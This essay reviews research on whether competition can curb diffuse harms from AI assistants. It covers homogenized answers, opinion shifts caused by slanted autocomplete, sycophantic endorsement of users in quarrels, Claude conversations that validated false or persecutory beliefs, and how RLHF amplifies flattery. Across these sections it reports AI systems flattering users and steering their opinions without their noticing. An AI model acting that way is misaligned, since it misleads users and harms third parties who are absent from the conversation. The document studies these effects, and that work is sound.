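Self-interested users all choose the standard assistant, as before. But the rival makes it much cheaper to act on conscience. Giving up assistants entirely made sense only for someone who weighed a stranger's dollar at more than two-thirds of their own. Someone who switches sacrifices $2 to spare others $12, so a weight of just over one-sixth is enough. In general the weight must exceed

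(value lost by switching) ÷ (harm avoided by switching)

If the careful assistant is just as good as the standard one, even slight concern for other people is enough reason to choose it. Bregman described the choice between ChatGPT and its rivals in roughly those terms, saying that the alternatives were "just as good or better". Competition can therefore correct a diffuse harm when users give up almost nothing by choosing the careful assistant, and it becomes less effective as they have to give up more.

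A small group of conscientious customers might keep the careful company in business without solving the problem. If one user in ten switches, total harm falls by only 8%, and the switchers end up worse off than the people who stayed. The example also assumes that users know how much harm each assistant does, but nobody has measured this, and any company can advertise its assistant as good for democracy.

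There is little direct evidence on what happens when a company's efforts to avoid harm make its product less pleasant. The closest case is the return of GPT-4o, which is discouraging because users rejected a replacement that OpenAI considered better in most ways but they found colder. The parallel is loose, though, because OpenAI hadn't presented the change as a sacrifice for the public good, and users might accept such a sacrifice if a company explained it.

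The UnHerd essay defends markets with the example of Mammoth Nation, a right-wing alternative to Amazon that hardly anyone uses, because even Republicans care more about fast delivery than about supporting a company that shares their politics. The essay takes this as a sign that a politically slanted assistant would fail. But an assistant that protected local newspapers and answered more slowly as a result could fail for the same reason.

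### How competition can make things worse

*ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (Zhang, 2024) expresses more confidence in competition between sources of information. It argues that the risks in what assistants say come from the whole information ecosystem, and that society should share the work of managing them instead of leaving it to chatbot companies. On this view, a mistaken assistant is one source among many, and the others can correct it. That works less well if rival assistants make the same mistakes, or if people stop consulting other sources.

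The opposite view is that competition pushes companies towards whatever keeps people using the product. An essay in the Miami Herald argues that a company whose assistant is designed to please, and then funded by advertising, has every incentive to have it validate users' political grievances. Long, enjoyable conversations give advertisers more time with each user, and firm disagreement may cut those conversations short. This weakens the claim in Vox, because a company that sells its users' attention may not profit from accuracy the way a company that sells answers does.

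AI companies are moving somewhat towards advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus had already carried or tried ads by then, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026). The number of ads shown in ChatGPT grew more than sevenfold from March to May, though from a low base, according to Huang. The Schneier on Security essay warns that companies could manipulate users for advertisers' benefit. That is a forecast, and the growth in advertising doesn't by itself show that anyone has changed an assistant's answers.

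The UnHerd and Miami Herald essays disagree less than they seem to. Few people would knowingly buy an assistant that promised to flatter them, but they might stay longest with one that flattered them without saying so. Matthews thinks lawsuits may prevent the worst of this, because companies expect to pay large sums to people whom sycophantic assistants have hurt. If he is right, courts would correct companies on behalf of users with serious individual injuries, but not on behalf of a voter whose assistant has made her slightly more sure of herself, because she would have no grounds to sue.

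Social media is a warning about relying on competition. The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* points out that TikTok broke Meta's dominance, and that TikTok, YouTube and Meta's Reels now use recommended short videos to compete for attention. This competition has done little for people who worry about what such feeds do to users. The article therefore argues that antitrust law, which is mainly about whether a company can keep prices high, probably doesn't address the main problem.

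More competitors can also weaken each company's reason to maintain something they all use, which is Olson's problem with companies in place of users. Suppose that reporting on local councils costs $1 million a year and improves assistants' answers enough to earn AI companies $3 million, divided according to their share of users. A company with half the users gains $1.5 million and would pay for the reporting by itself. If five companies each have a fifth of the users, each gains $600,000 and none will pay alone, although together they would come out $2 million ahead.

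By Huang's figures, ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, so the market is moving in that direction. But a dominant company would protect only what improves its own answers. It would have no more reason than a small one to prevent a flood of court filings, and it would have less to fear from a boycott because its users would have fewer good alternatives.

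## Whether opinions and writing are becoming more alike

Switching AI companies can protect variety only if the new company's assistant gives different answers. People who worry about homogenization usually believe that assistants give similar answers, and also that their users write alike and come to hold the same opinions.

AI drafts, the writing people send, and people's opinions can each become more alike without the others doing so. ChatGPT and Claude might draft almost the same letter about a library closure, but a woman who rewrites the draft still sends something of her own. A thousand people might send almost the same letter and still disagree about most things, because they borrowed only the wording. And if people ask an assistant what to think but do their own writing, their opinions could converge while their letters stay as varied as before.

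### How researchers measure similarity

Nobody can read and compare hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually leave the comparison to a program. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares the directions in which two vectors, *a* and *b*, point:

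similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0.

The table uses invented vectors of three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns time, water and theft. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a plain meaning.

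| Text | Time | Water | Theft | Similarity to "Time is a river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Time is a stream" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "Time is a thief" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| "A burglar took the silver" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

The river and thief metaphors have only time in common, so the numerator is 3 × 3 = 9. Each vector has a length of √13, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 13, or about 0.69. The metaphors express different ideas but score high because they have the same subject.

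### Whether different models give the same answers

The best-known test is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and picked 100 of them, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, on settings that allow plenty of randomness.

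They then averaged the similarity of the 50 answers that one model gave to one request. The average passed 0.8 in 79% of cases, which they took as a sign of heavy repetition. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request were often nearly as similar as answers from one model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The average between the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

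Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy a test. In the invented example, it compares the river with the burglar, when it should compare the river with the thief. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and sorted them by idea in two ways. An algorithm grouped answers whose vectors lay close together, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read the texts and labelled the main idea of each. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, so a score above that threshold doesn't show that two answers make the same point.

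Part of the original finding still holds. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The models' metaphors for time are also very uniform. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main groups, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the original answers they examined and weaving in only 3%, with the rest spread over many other comparisons. Time was also an unusually favourable subject for finding uniformity, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

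Models may also favour the river because people do. It has been a metaphor for time since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and a model that learned from human writing would be expected to repeat it. Only human answers to the same requests could show whether this is the reason. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

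Two other studies do compare models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares volunteers' answers from a public dataset with the answers that 23 models anyone can download gave to the same 390 requests, in 13 languages.

| Who gave the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
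| Two different people | 0.657 |

On these figures, using a second model closes just over half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The dataset had only about three human answers to each request, and the models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and still found that a single model repeats itself more than people repeat one another. They did not report the same check for pairs of different models. Their sample leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

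*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes those three and doesn't use embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and counted exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human figures.

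Someone who asks two of these models to name a tree has roughly a 90% chance of getting "oak" from both. When models don't give the most common answer, they also tend to give the same alternative. For example, mustard accounts for 91% of the condiments they name other than ketchup. Choosing among the big companies' models doesn't help, because their answers are slightly more concentrated than those of the full set.

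It is well established that models vary less than people, even when the models come from different companies. Neither the length of an answer nor the quirks of an embedding can account for these results. Similar answers about trees are harmless, and they may be weak evidence that models agree on housing policy. But most of the models that Gürdal and Torul tested leaned towards the same group of economists, so the similarity extends to some questions that matter. It is still unclear how much less models vary than people on disputed public questions.

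### Where the likeness comes from

Word frequency doesn't explain the models' favourites. If models chose among their own answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourite in a category would make up about 12% of answers on average, but it makes up 63%. Parikh examined published versions of several open models from different stages of training. The largest shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good replies.

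Training models on human approval may add to the effect. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and the raters often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. The automatic scorers that companies use in training matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed. A model trained on such scores could favour one answer even when people would be equally happy with several.

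Companies make these decisions, but users can influence the result. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers that Claude could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A user can therefore get less predictable answers from the assistant she already has. But the woman with the library letter has no reason to ask for them, because an ordinary letter suits her.

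### Whether people who use AI write alike

People can change what a model gives them, so similarity between models doesn't necessarily make people's writing similar. The finding that AI makes individuals more creative but their work less varied as a group goes back to *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories before learning whether AI had been used.

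Readers rated the stories of writers who could ask for five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure mainly of how publishable a story seemed. The writers who had scored as least creative on an earlier word test gained the most. Readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written, which brought them level with the stories of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

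The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with five. The scores of unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so the rise was about a tenth of the ordinary range. Writers seem to have stayed close to the ideas they were given, since their stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gets a better story but readers get a narrower selection. The narrowing was small, and the study tested only one task.

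In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) argue that experiments like this one overstate the effect. Participants who earn nothing extra for originality may take the first suggestion and finish quickly, whereas someone applying to a university has good reason to stand out. Many experiments also allow only one kind of help, such as a starting idea, while real users go back and forth with an assistant.

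Two trials tested this, one with 200 people writing short stories and the other with 400 writing a sales pitch for a camera. In each trial, half the participants could use an assistant freely. Half of all participants competed for a bonus for the most original work, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

The assistant's first drafts closely resembled one another, and many of its stories opened with "I woke up", but editing made the finished texts much more varied. In the story trial, texts by people who kept little of the AI's wording were about as varied as texts by people who wrote alone. Paying for originality also increased variety among AI users in the camera trial, on six of seven embedding measures, but the difference in the smaller story trial was not statistically significant.

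Texts written with the AI assistant were still significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons across both trials and both kinds of bonus. In the story trial, people varied the wording but left the deeper structure and style more uniform. Jo and Raghavan are right that incentives matter, but their results show that some homogenization remains when people try to be original.

The effect also depends on which incentives people face outside the laboratory. Applicants and advertisers compete for attention, so the experiments with a prize may apply well to them. A letter to an MP, a complaint to a landlord or a report for a manager only has to be good enough, so the experiments without a prize are probably a better guide to that kind of writing. The effect may also grow as people use AI more. Participants with more experience of AI kept more of its text, but this may be because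 people who like AI text use AI more.

### When AI adds variety

One large experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Each participant first saw a few examples, which came either entirely from earlier participants or partly from ChatGPT, depending on the group. Each new answer became an example for the next person, in chains of 20.

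When AI supplied many of the examples, people's ideas differed more from one another but were no more creative. The ideas from ChatGPT interrupted a process seen in the chains without AI, where ideas grew more alike as people picked up what their predecessors had written.

The result is consistent with Doshi and Hauser's because the two studies differ in what people would have seen without AI. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked alone, so any shared source of ideas could only make their work more alike. The volunteers in the chains were already copying one another, and ChatGPT gave them other ideas to consider. They also only read the AI's ideas, mixed in with other people's, and didn't ask an assistant to help with their own. By this reasoning, an assistant is more likely to reduce variety when a person consults it in private at the start of a task, and more likely to add variety in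 a group whose members keep repeating the same ideas.

Evidence from outside the laboratory, such as the Change.org petitions, also points mainly towards sameness. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found writing styles becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. It also describes an experiment in which Indian participants who used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food wrote more like Americans and included fewer details of local ritual and custom. The trends on Reddit and in journals could partly have other causes, such as changes in who posts and publishes. Such causes are less likely to explain the change in the petitions, which became more alike after a particular tool was launched.

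People who write with an assistant tend to write more alike. The effect ranges from negligible to substantial, depending on how much of the assistant's text they keep.

### Whether people come to hold the same opinions

People can adopt an AI's wording without adopting its opinions. In the trial by Argyle and colleagues, AI suggestions improved people's conversations but didn't change their views on policy.

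In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the hivemind researchers, measured changes in the positions of both the person and the chatbot during a conversation. They gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the question with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal details about the participant, including age, occupation and general opinions. A third group only read a statement and could search the web. Both the chatbot and the statement always argued against the participant's view.

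| Group | Average movement of people | Average movement of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated a chatbot with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The figures are points on a five-point scale, and they count movement in either direction, so ordinary wavering inflates them. The debates moved participants more than reading the statement did, but the difference was less than 0.2 points. The chatbot moved further than the participants. In 89 of the 166 debates the gap closed mainly because the chatbot moved toward the participant, and in 36 mainly because the participant moved toward the chatbot. Both were most likely to shift after the participant told a personal story.

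If assistants behave like this in everyday use, they would do little to make everyone agree. A supporter and an opponent of GPS tracking would each end up with a chatbot closer to their own side. Opinions across the population would stay varied, but each person would hear less disagreement, which is a familiar problem with sycophancy.

Everyday use is different, however. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue a case, so it had a position to retreat from, and participants knew they were in a debate. People may be less guarded when an assistant is summarizing an issue or helping with a letter. In experiments with writing tools that quietly suggest one side's arguments, users' opinions shifted towards that side. The chatbot conversations also lasted only ten minutes, so they can't show the effect of years of small influences.

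Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, tried to look further ahead with a simulation. They ran 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, using language models to play both the people and the assistant. Over seven rounds, the simulated people heard from one another and the assistant, then updated their opinions. A neutral assistant had much more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. They suggest that similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views, which is close to what happened in the chains of volunteers.

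They rightly present their results as hypotheses for later research. Models give less varied answers than people do, so a public simulated with models may be too uniform from the start. Using such a simulation to estimate how far real opinions are converging would be risky.

The more direct test is to survey the same population repeatedly and check whether its opinions become less spread out, especially among people who use assistants heavily. A small effect would be hard to detect. Suppose opinions on a question follow a bell curve, and an assistant's answer lies at the public's average. Suppose also that a tenth of the public, about the share who use a chatbot for news each week, moves a fifth of the way towards that answer, which is the weight Burn-Murdoch assumed.

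| Share of the public that moves | Fall in the spread of opinion | Would two surveys of 1,000 people show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | No, since chance alone typically produces a gap of about 3% |
| 50% | 9.4% | Probably |

Pollsters would need about 24,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall. They would also have to separate it from other influences on opinion over the same years, including elections and social media. Ordinary polls could therefore miss a modest convergence, though they should show a large one on a familiar question.

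The claim that assistants are making people's opinions more alike is plausible but not yet proven. Inferring lasting effects from short experiments is a general weakness in this research. Sourati and colleagues note that the field lacks longitudinal studies of how prolonged use affects memory and reasoning.

### What a loss of variety would cost

Sourati and colleagues make the fullest case that growing similarity in how people think and write could harm society. They draw on older research that found that groups solve hard problems better when members approach them differently, and that new ideas often come from combining distant ones. In their example, Menominee children, who are Native American, often group animals that live together or depend on one another, while European-American children tend to group them by biological type. A town that wanted to restore a lake could use both ways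 of thinking.

A group can do better with a variety of methods than with everyone using the best one. Suppose three teams attack a problem with the same method, which works on 60% of such problems. When it fails for one team it fails for all, so the problem is solved 60% of the time. If the teams use three unrelated methods that each work only 40% of the time, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. Sourati and colleagues cite theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that decisions can get worse overall when everybody adopts the same algorithm, however good it is.

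The argument is sound, but it concerns variety of methods and knowledge, while most of the measured losses are in wording, style and story ideas. The review relies more on inference when it discusses reasoning. It points out that developers train and prompt models to work through problems in explicit steps, and warns that users may come to see this as the only proper way to think. That might happen, but the review cites no measurement of it across a population. AI systems can also supply methods that nobody in a group would have tried, as ChatGPT did for the volunteers.

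Sourati and colleagues regret that AI-edited writing carries fewer traces of the writer's personality, region and background. An MP who reads a hundred polished letters learns less about who is writing and how strongly they feel. But the polish may help someone whose spelling or grammar would have led an official to take her less seriously.

The evidence is therefore strongest for similarity between models, which does little damage by itself, and weakest for similarity of opinion, which could do the most. Users can restore some variety by asking for something unusual, consulting a second model or rewriting the draft, but this takes effort that mainly benefits other people. Jo and Raghavan got more original camera pitches by paying for them, an incentive that someone writing a library letter doesn't have.

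## Whether users notice the influence and whether they like it

A user who rewrites a draft because it doesn't sound like her has noticed the assistant's influence. Influence on her opinions is harder to notice, and noticing is the first of the four conditions for users to punish a company. Worse, users may like the influence and reward the company for it.

### How a biased autocomplete moved opinions

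In a March 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and five colleagues reported the most direct test of whether users notice the influence. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. Across two experiments, the researchers asked 2,582 people to write a short essay on a disputed question in a program built to look like an ordinary word processor. As some of them typed, an AI model suggested a continuation of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key.

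The researchers had told the model to favour one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view", the model suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. Some received suggestions from the model, which favoured the tests, some read a list of the model's arguments before writing alone, and some had neither. Everyone then gave their opinions on testing and on unrelated subjects, which were included to hide the purpose of the study. On a five-point scale, people who had received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's side than people who had neither. The list had a weaker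 effect, so the arguments alone can't be the whole explanation.

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions also shifted. They aren't a random sample, because they chose to refuse. But people who refuse arguments for testing are probably more opposed to it than average, which would, if anything, make the measured shift too small.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The model leaned left or right depending on the subject. People who received its suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the model's, while those who wrote alone didn't move.

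Few participants noticed the influence. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected outright the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The first answer is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because people already persuaded by the suggestions would find them reasonable. For the same reason, users can't easily check themselves for this kind of influence.

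### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the suggestions if they knew about the slant. In the second experiment, they warned some participants beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure changed how far participants' opinions moved.

The researchers don't know why. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations for the shift itself: people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or writing may make one side's arguments easier to recall. Because all three start with the person's own essay, a warning about the tool may come too early or too late to prevent the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether the warning would work better beside each suggestion.

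Warnings have partly worked elsewhere. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to act as doctors and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, with help from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. People told that the system was wrong 20% of the time adopted fewer of its errors than people told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Even so, warned people who used the AI made more mistakes than people who worked without it. The task was also unusually easy to check, unlike a question such as the death penalty, because the diagnosis depended only on whether a picture had more dark or light cells.

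DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more pointed warning. ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief they held that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. They still engaged with ChatGPT, writing more and arguing harder than the participants who saw no warning.

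A warning therefore seems to work better when it identifies an opponent. But lower trust makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. ChatGPT argued for the economists' consensus in this experiment, so the people who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

The partisan warning also made people less willing to use AI this way again, so a company could lose customers over a reported bias even if the report did little to undo the bias's effects. But that would probably take a partisan story, as with the QuitGPT boycott, and many slants don't favour a party.

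### From one essay to a whole population

Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, told Science News that changing the result of an American election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. The experiments don't show that an assistant could do this. They measured opinions shortly after a single writing task, and nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. Vicente and Matute found in earlier work that people kept making an AI system's mistakes after its help stopped, but they tested this only within one laboratory task.

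The researchers also made their model take a side, whereas ordinary assistants are usually less biased. Few people write about fracking in a given month. If one person in ten did so with an equally biased assistant, and the full half-point shift lasted, average public opinion would move by about 0.05 points, which could be enough to change the result of a close election.

Naaman also expects such tools to make people's thoughts more alike, but a shift in average opinion doesn't imply that. If everyone moved half a point in the same direction, they would still disagree as much as before. The spread of opinion would narrow only if people far from the assistant's position moved more than people close to it.

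### Flattery in personal quarrels

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel can see from its answer that it has taken a side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often assistants take the user's side and how users respond. They began with 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| What the models responded to | Number | Models that endorsed the user's action, on average | People who did |
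|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48 points more than people | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | – |

In the headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from a rate of zero. The first and third rows count only responses that clearly took a side. The median model took a side on 885 of the requests for advice and 1,432 of the harmful acts, so a typical assistant avoided taking a side more often than it took one.

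Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be flattering or critical.

| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
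|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who received flattery with people who received criticism. Repair meant apologizing, taking a first step or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of those criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those flattered. A warmer tone did not change these effects, and neither did believing that a human had written the reply.

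Participants rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". These participants didn't think they were getting a flattering model, so the UnHerd essay may still be right that few people would knowingly choose one.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues left one out because participants often read neutral replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. The experiments also measured only people's stated intentions after one conversation, not whether they later apologized or came back to the chatbot.

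### The person outside the conversation

Suppose a man forgets his friend's birthday dinner and asks an assistant whether he should apologize. It tells him he has been under a lot of pressure and a real friend would understand. He feels better and doesn't call. His friend is harmed too, but she isn't in the conversation and can't rate it. She probably doesn't know an assistant was involved, so she can't blame the company that made it.

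Her loss is an externality. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than critical ones did, which is a likely reason for it. The man may lose too, if the friendship matters to him. The harm in a single quarrel isn't diffuse, because the friend may feel it keenly. It becomes diffuse only if millions of such conversations make people in general less ready to admit fault, which no one has measured.

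Some users are in the right, and a critical assistant could talk them into an apology they don't owe. The researchers had only one side of each story in the live conversations, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. The Reddit posts are better evidence of harm because other people had already judged the writers to be in the wrong.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

Laboratory participants may not behave like customers. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied real use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no one had to read them. They looked for conversations that might disempower users, which they defined as leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

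One of their examples resembles the library letter. Someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to draft a comment for a public consultation. If the draft misstates his position and he sends it anyway, he has acted against his own values without changing his mind.

The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Typically, Claude had validated something the user already believed. In some of these conversations, it agreed that strangers or government agencies were persecuting the user. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

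The researchers also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average for all three kinds of risk.

The ratings differed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average. Users who had acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude wrote and then feeling that "it wasn't me", gave much less. The researchers often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, so low ratings are expected. The first group matters more here because people have no reason to complain about a false belief they think is true.

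Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People with emotional problems might be more grateful for help than people with coding problems, although Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern within each subject. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow users over months.

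### How approval training works

Ratings can shape later models as well as record what users thought of earlier ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics of approval training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual technical name for the method.)

First, a model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. The company then trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that for two answers A and B

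chance that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.41 means about 60%. Finally, the company adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case,

new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(*βr*) ÷ *Z*

Here *β* is how hard the company pushes for higher scores, and *Z* is whatever number makes the chances add up to 1.

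Suppose the assistant can give the man who missed the dinner either a flattering answer or a candid one, and at first it gives each half the time. The table shows what happens if 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer.

| Strength of the push (*β*) | Chance of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (no approval training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Forty percent of raters preferred the candid answer, but a model trained strongly towards raters' preferences almost never gives it to the man. If 60% had preferred it, the model would almost never have flattered him.

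The same reasoning covers any behaviour. For a gentle push,

change in a behaviour ≈ *β* × covariance of the behaviour with the score

Covariance measures whether two things tend to rise and fall together, here across the answers the original model might give. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common if answers that show it tend to score well. Training has little effect when the original model gives nearly the same answer every time, because there are few alternatives to choose from.

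Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch produced more agreement with the user's mistake, and on the others it produced less.

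So approval training pushed towards the truth in most of these cases, but these cases had a known right answer. Raters have less to check an answer against when it gives advice about a quarrel or a political question, and they may rely more on how supportive it sounds.

### A harm that no rater feels

Suppose the flattering answer does the man's friend $100 worth of harm. The raters have never met her, and they choose the answer that reads better to them. The reward model predicts their choices, and training raises the score it assigns. Her loss plays no part in this process, so every figure in the table would be the same if it were $1 or $10,000. With a push of 5, her expected loss rises from $50 to $88 because the raters happen to like the answer that hurts her. If they had happened to dislike it, her expected loss would have fallen.

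A rater who knew about a diffuse harm would have almost no selfish reason to mark an answer down for it, just as a user has almost no selfish reason to stop using the assistant because of it.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also complain that effects on other people and on shared facts remain "mostly invisible" in current training. They want companies to offer a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being and measures results such as later regret. Measuring regret could show that the man eventually wishes he had apologized. It would miss what his friend lost if he never regretted it, so they also propose separate limits on harm to others.

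The argument is weaker against companies that train on more than user approval. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers now also use written principles, and they tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose from increasingly large batches. The share of disempowering answers chosen barely changed as the batches grew. A model that had only copied users' ratings would probably have raised it, so the other standards may have offset users' preference for such answers, but they didn't reduce the problem. However, the automated grader was inconsistent and may have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

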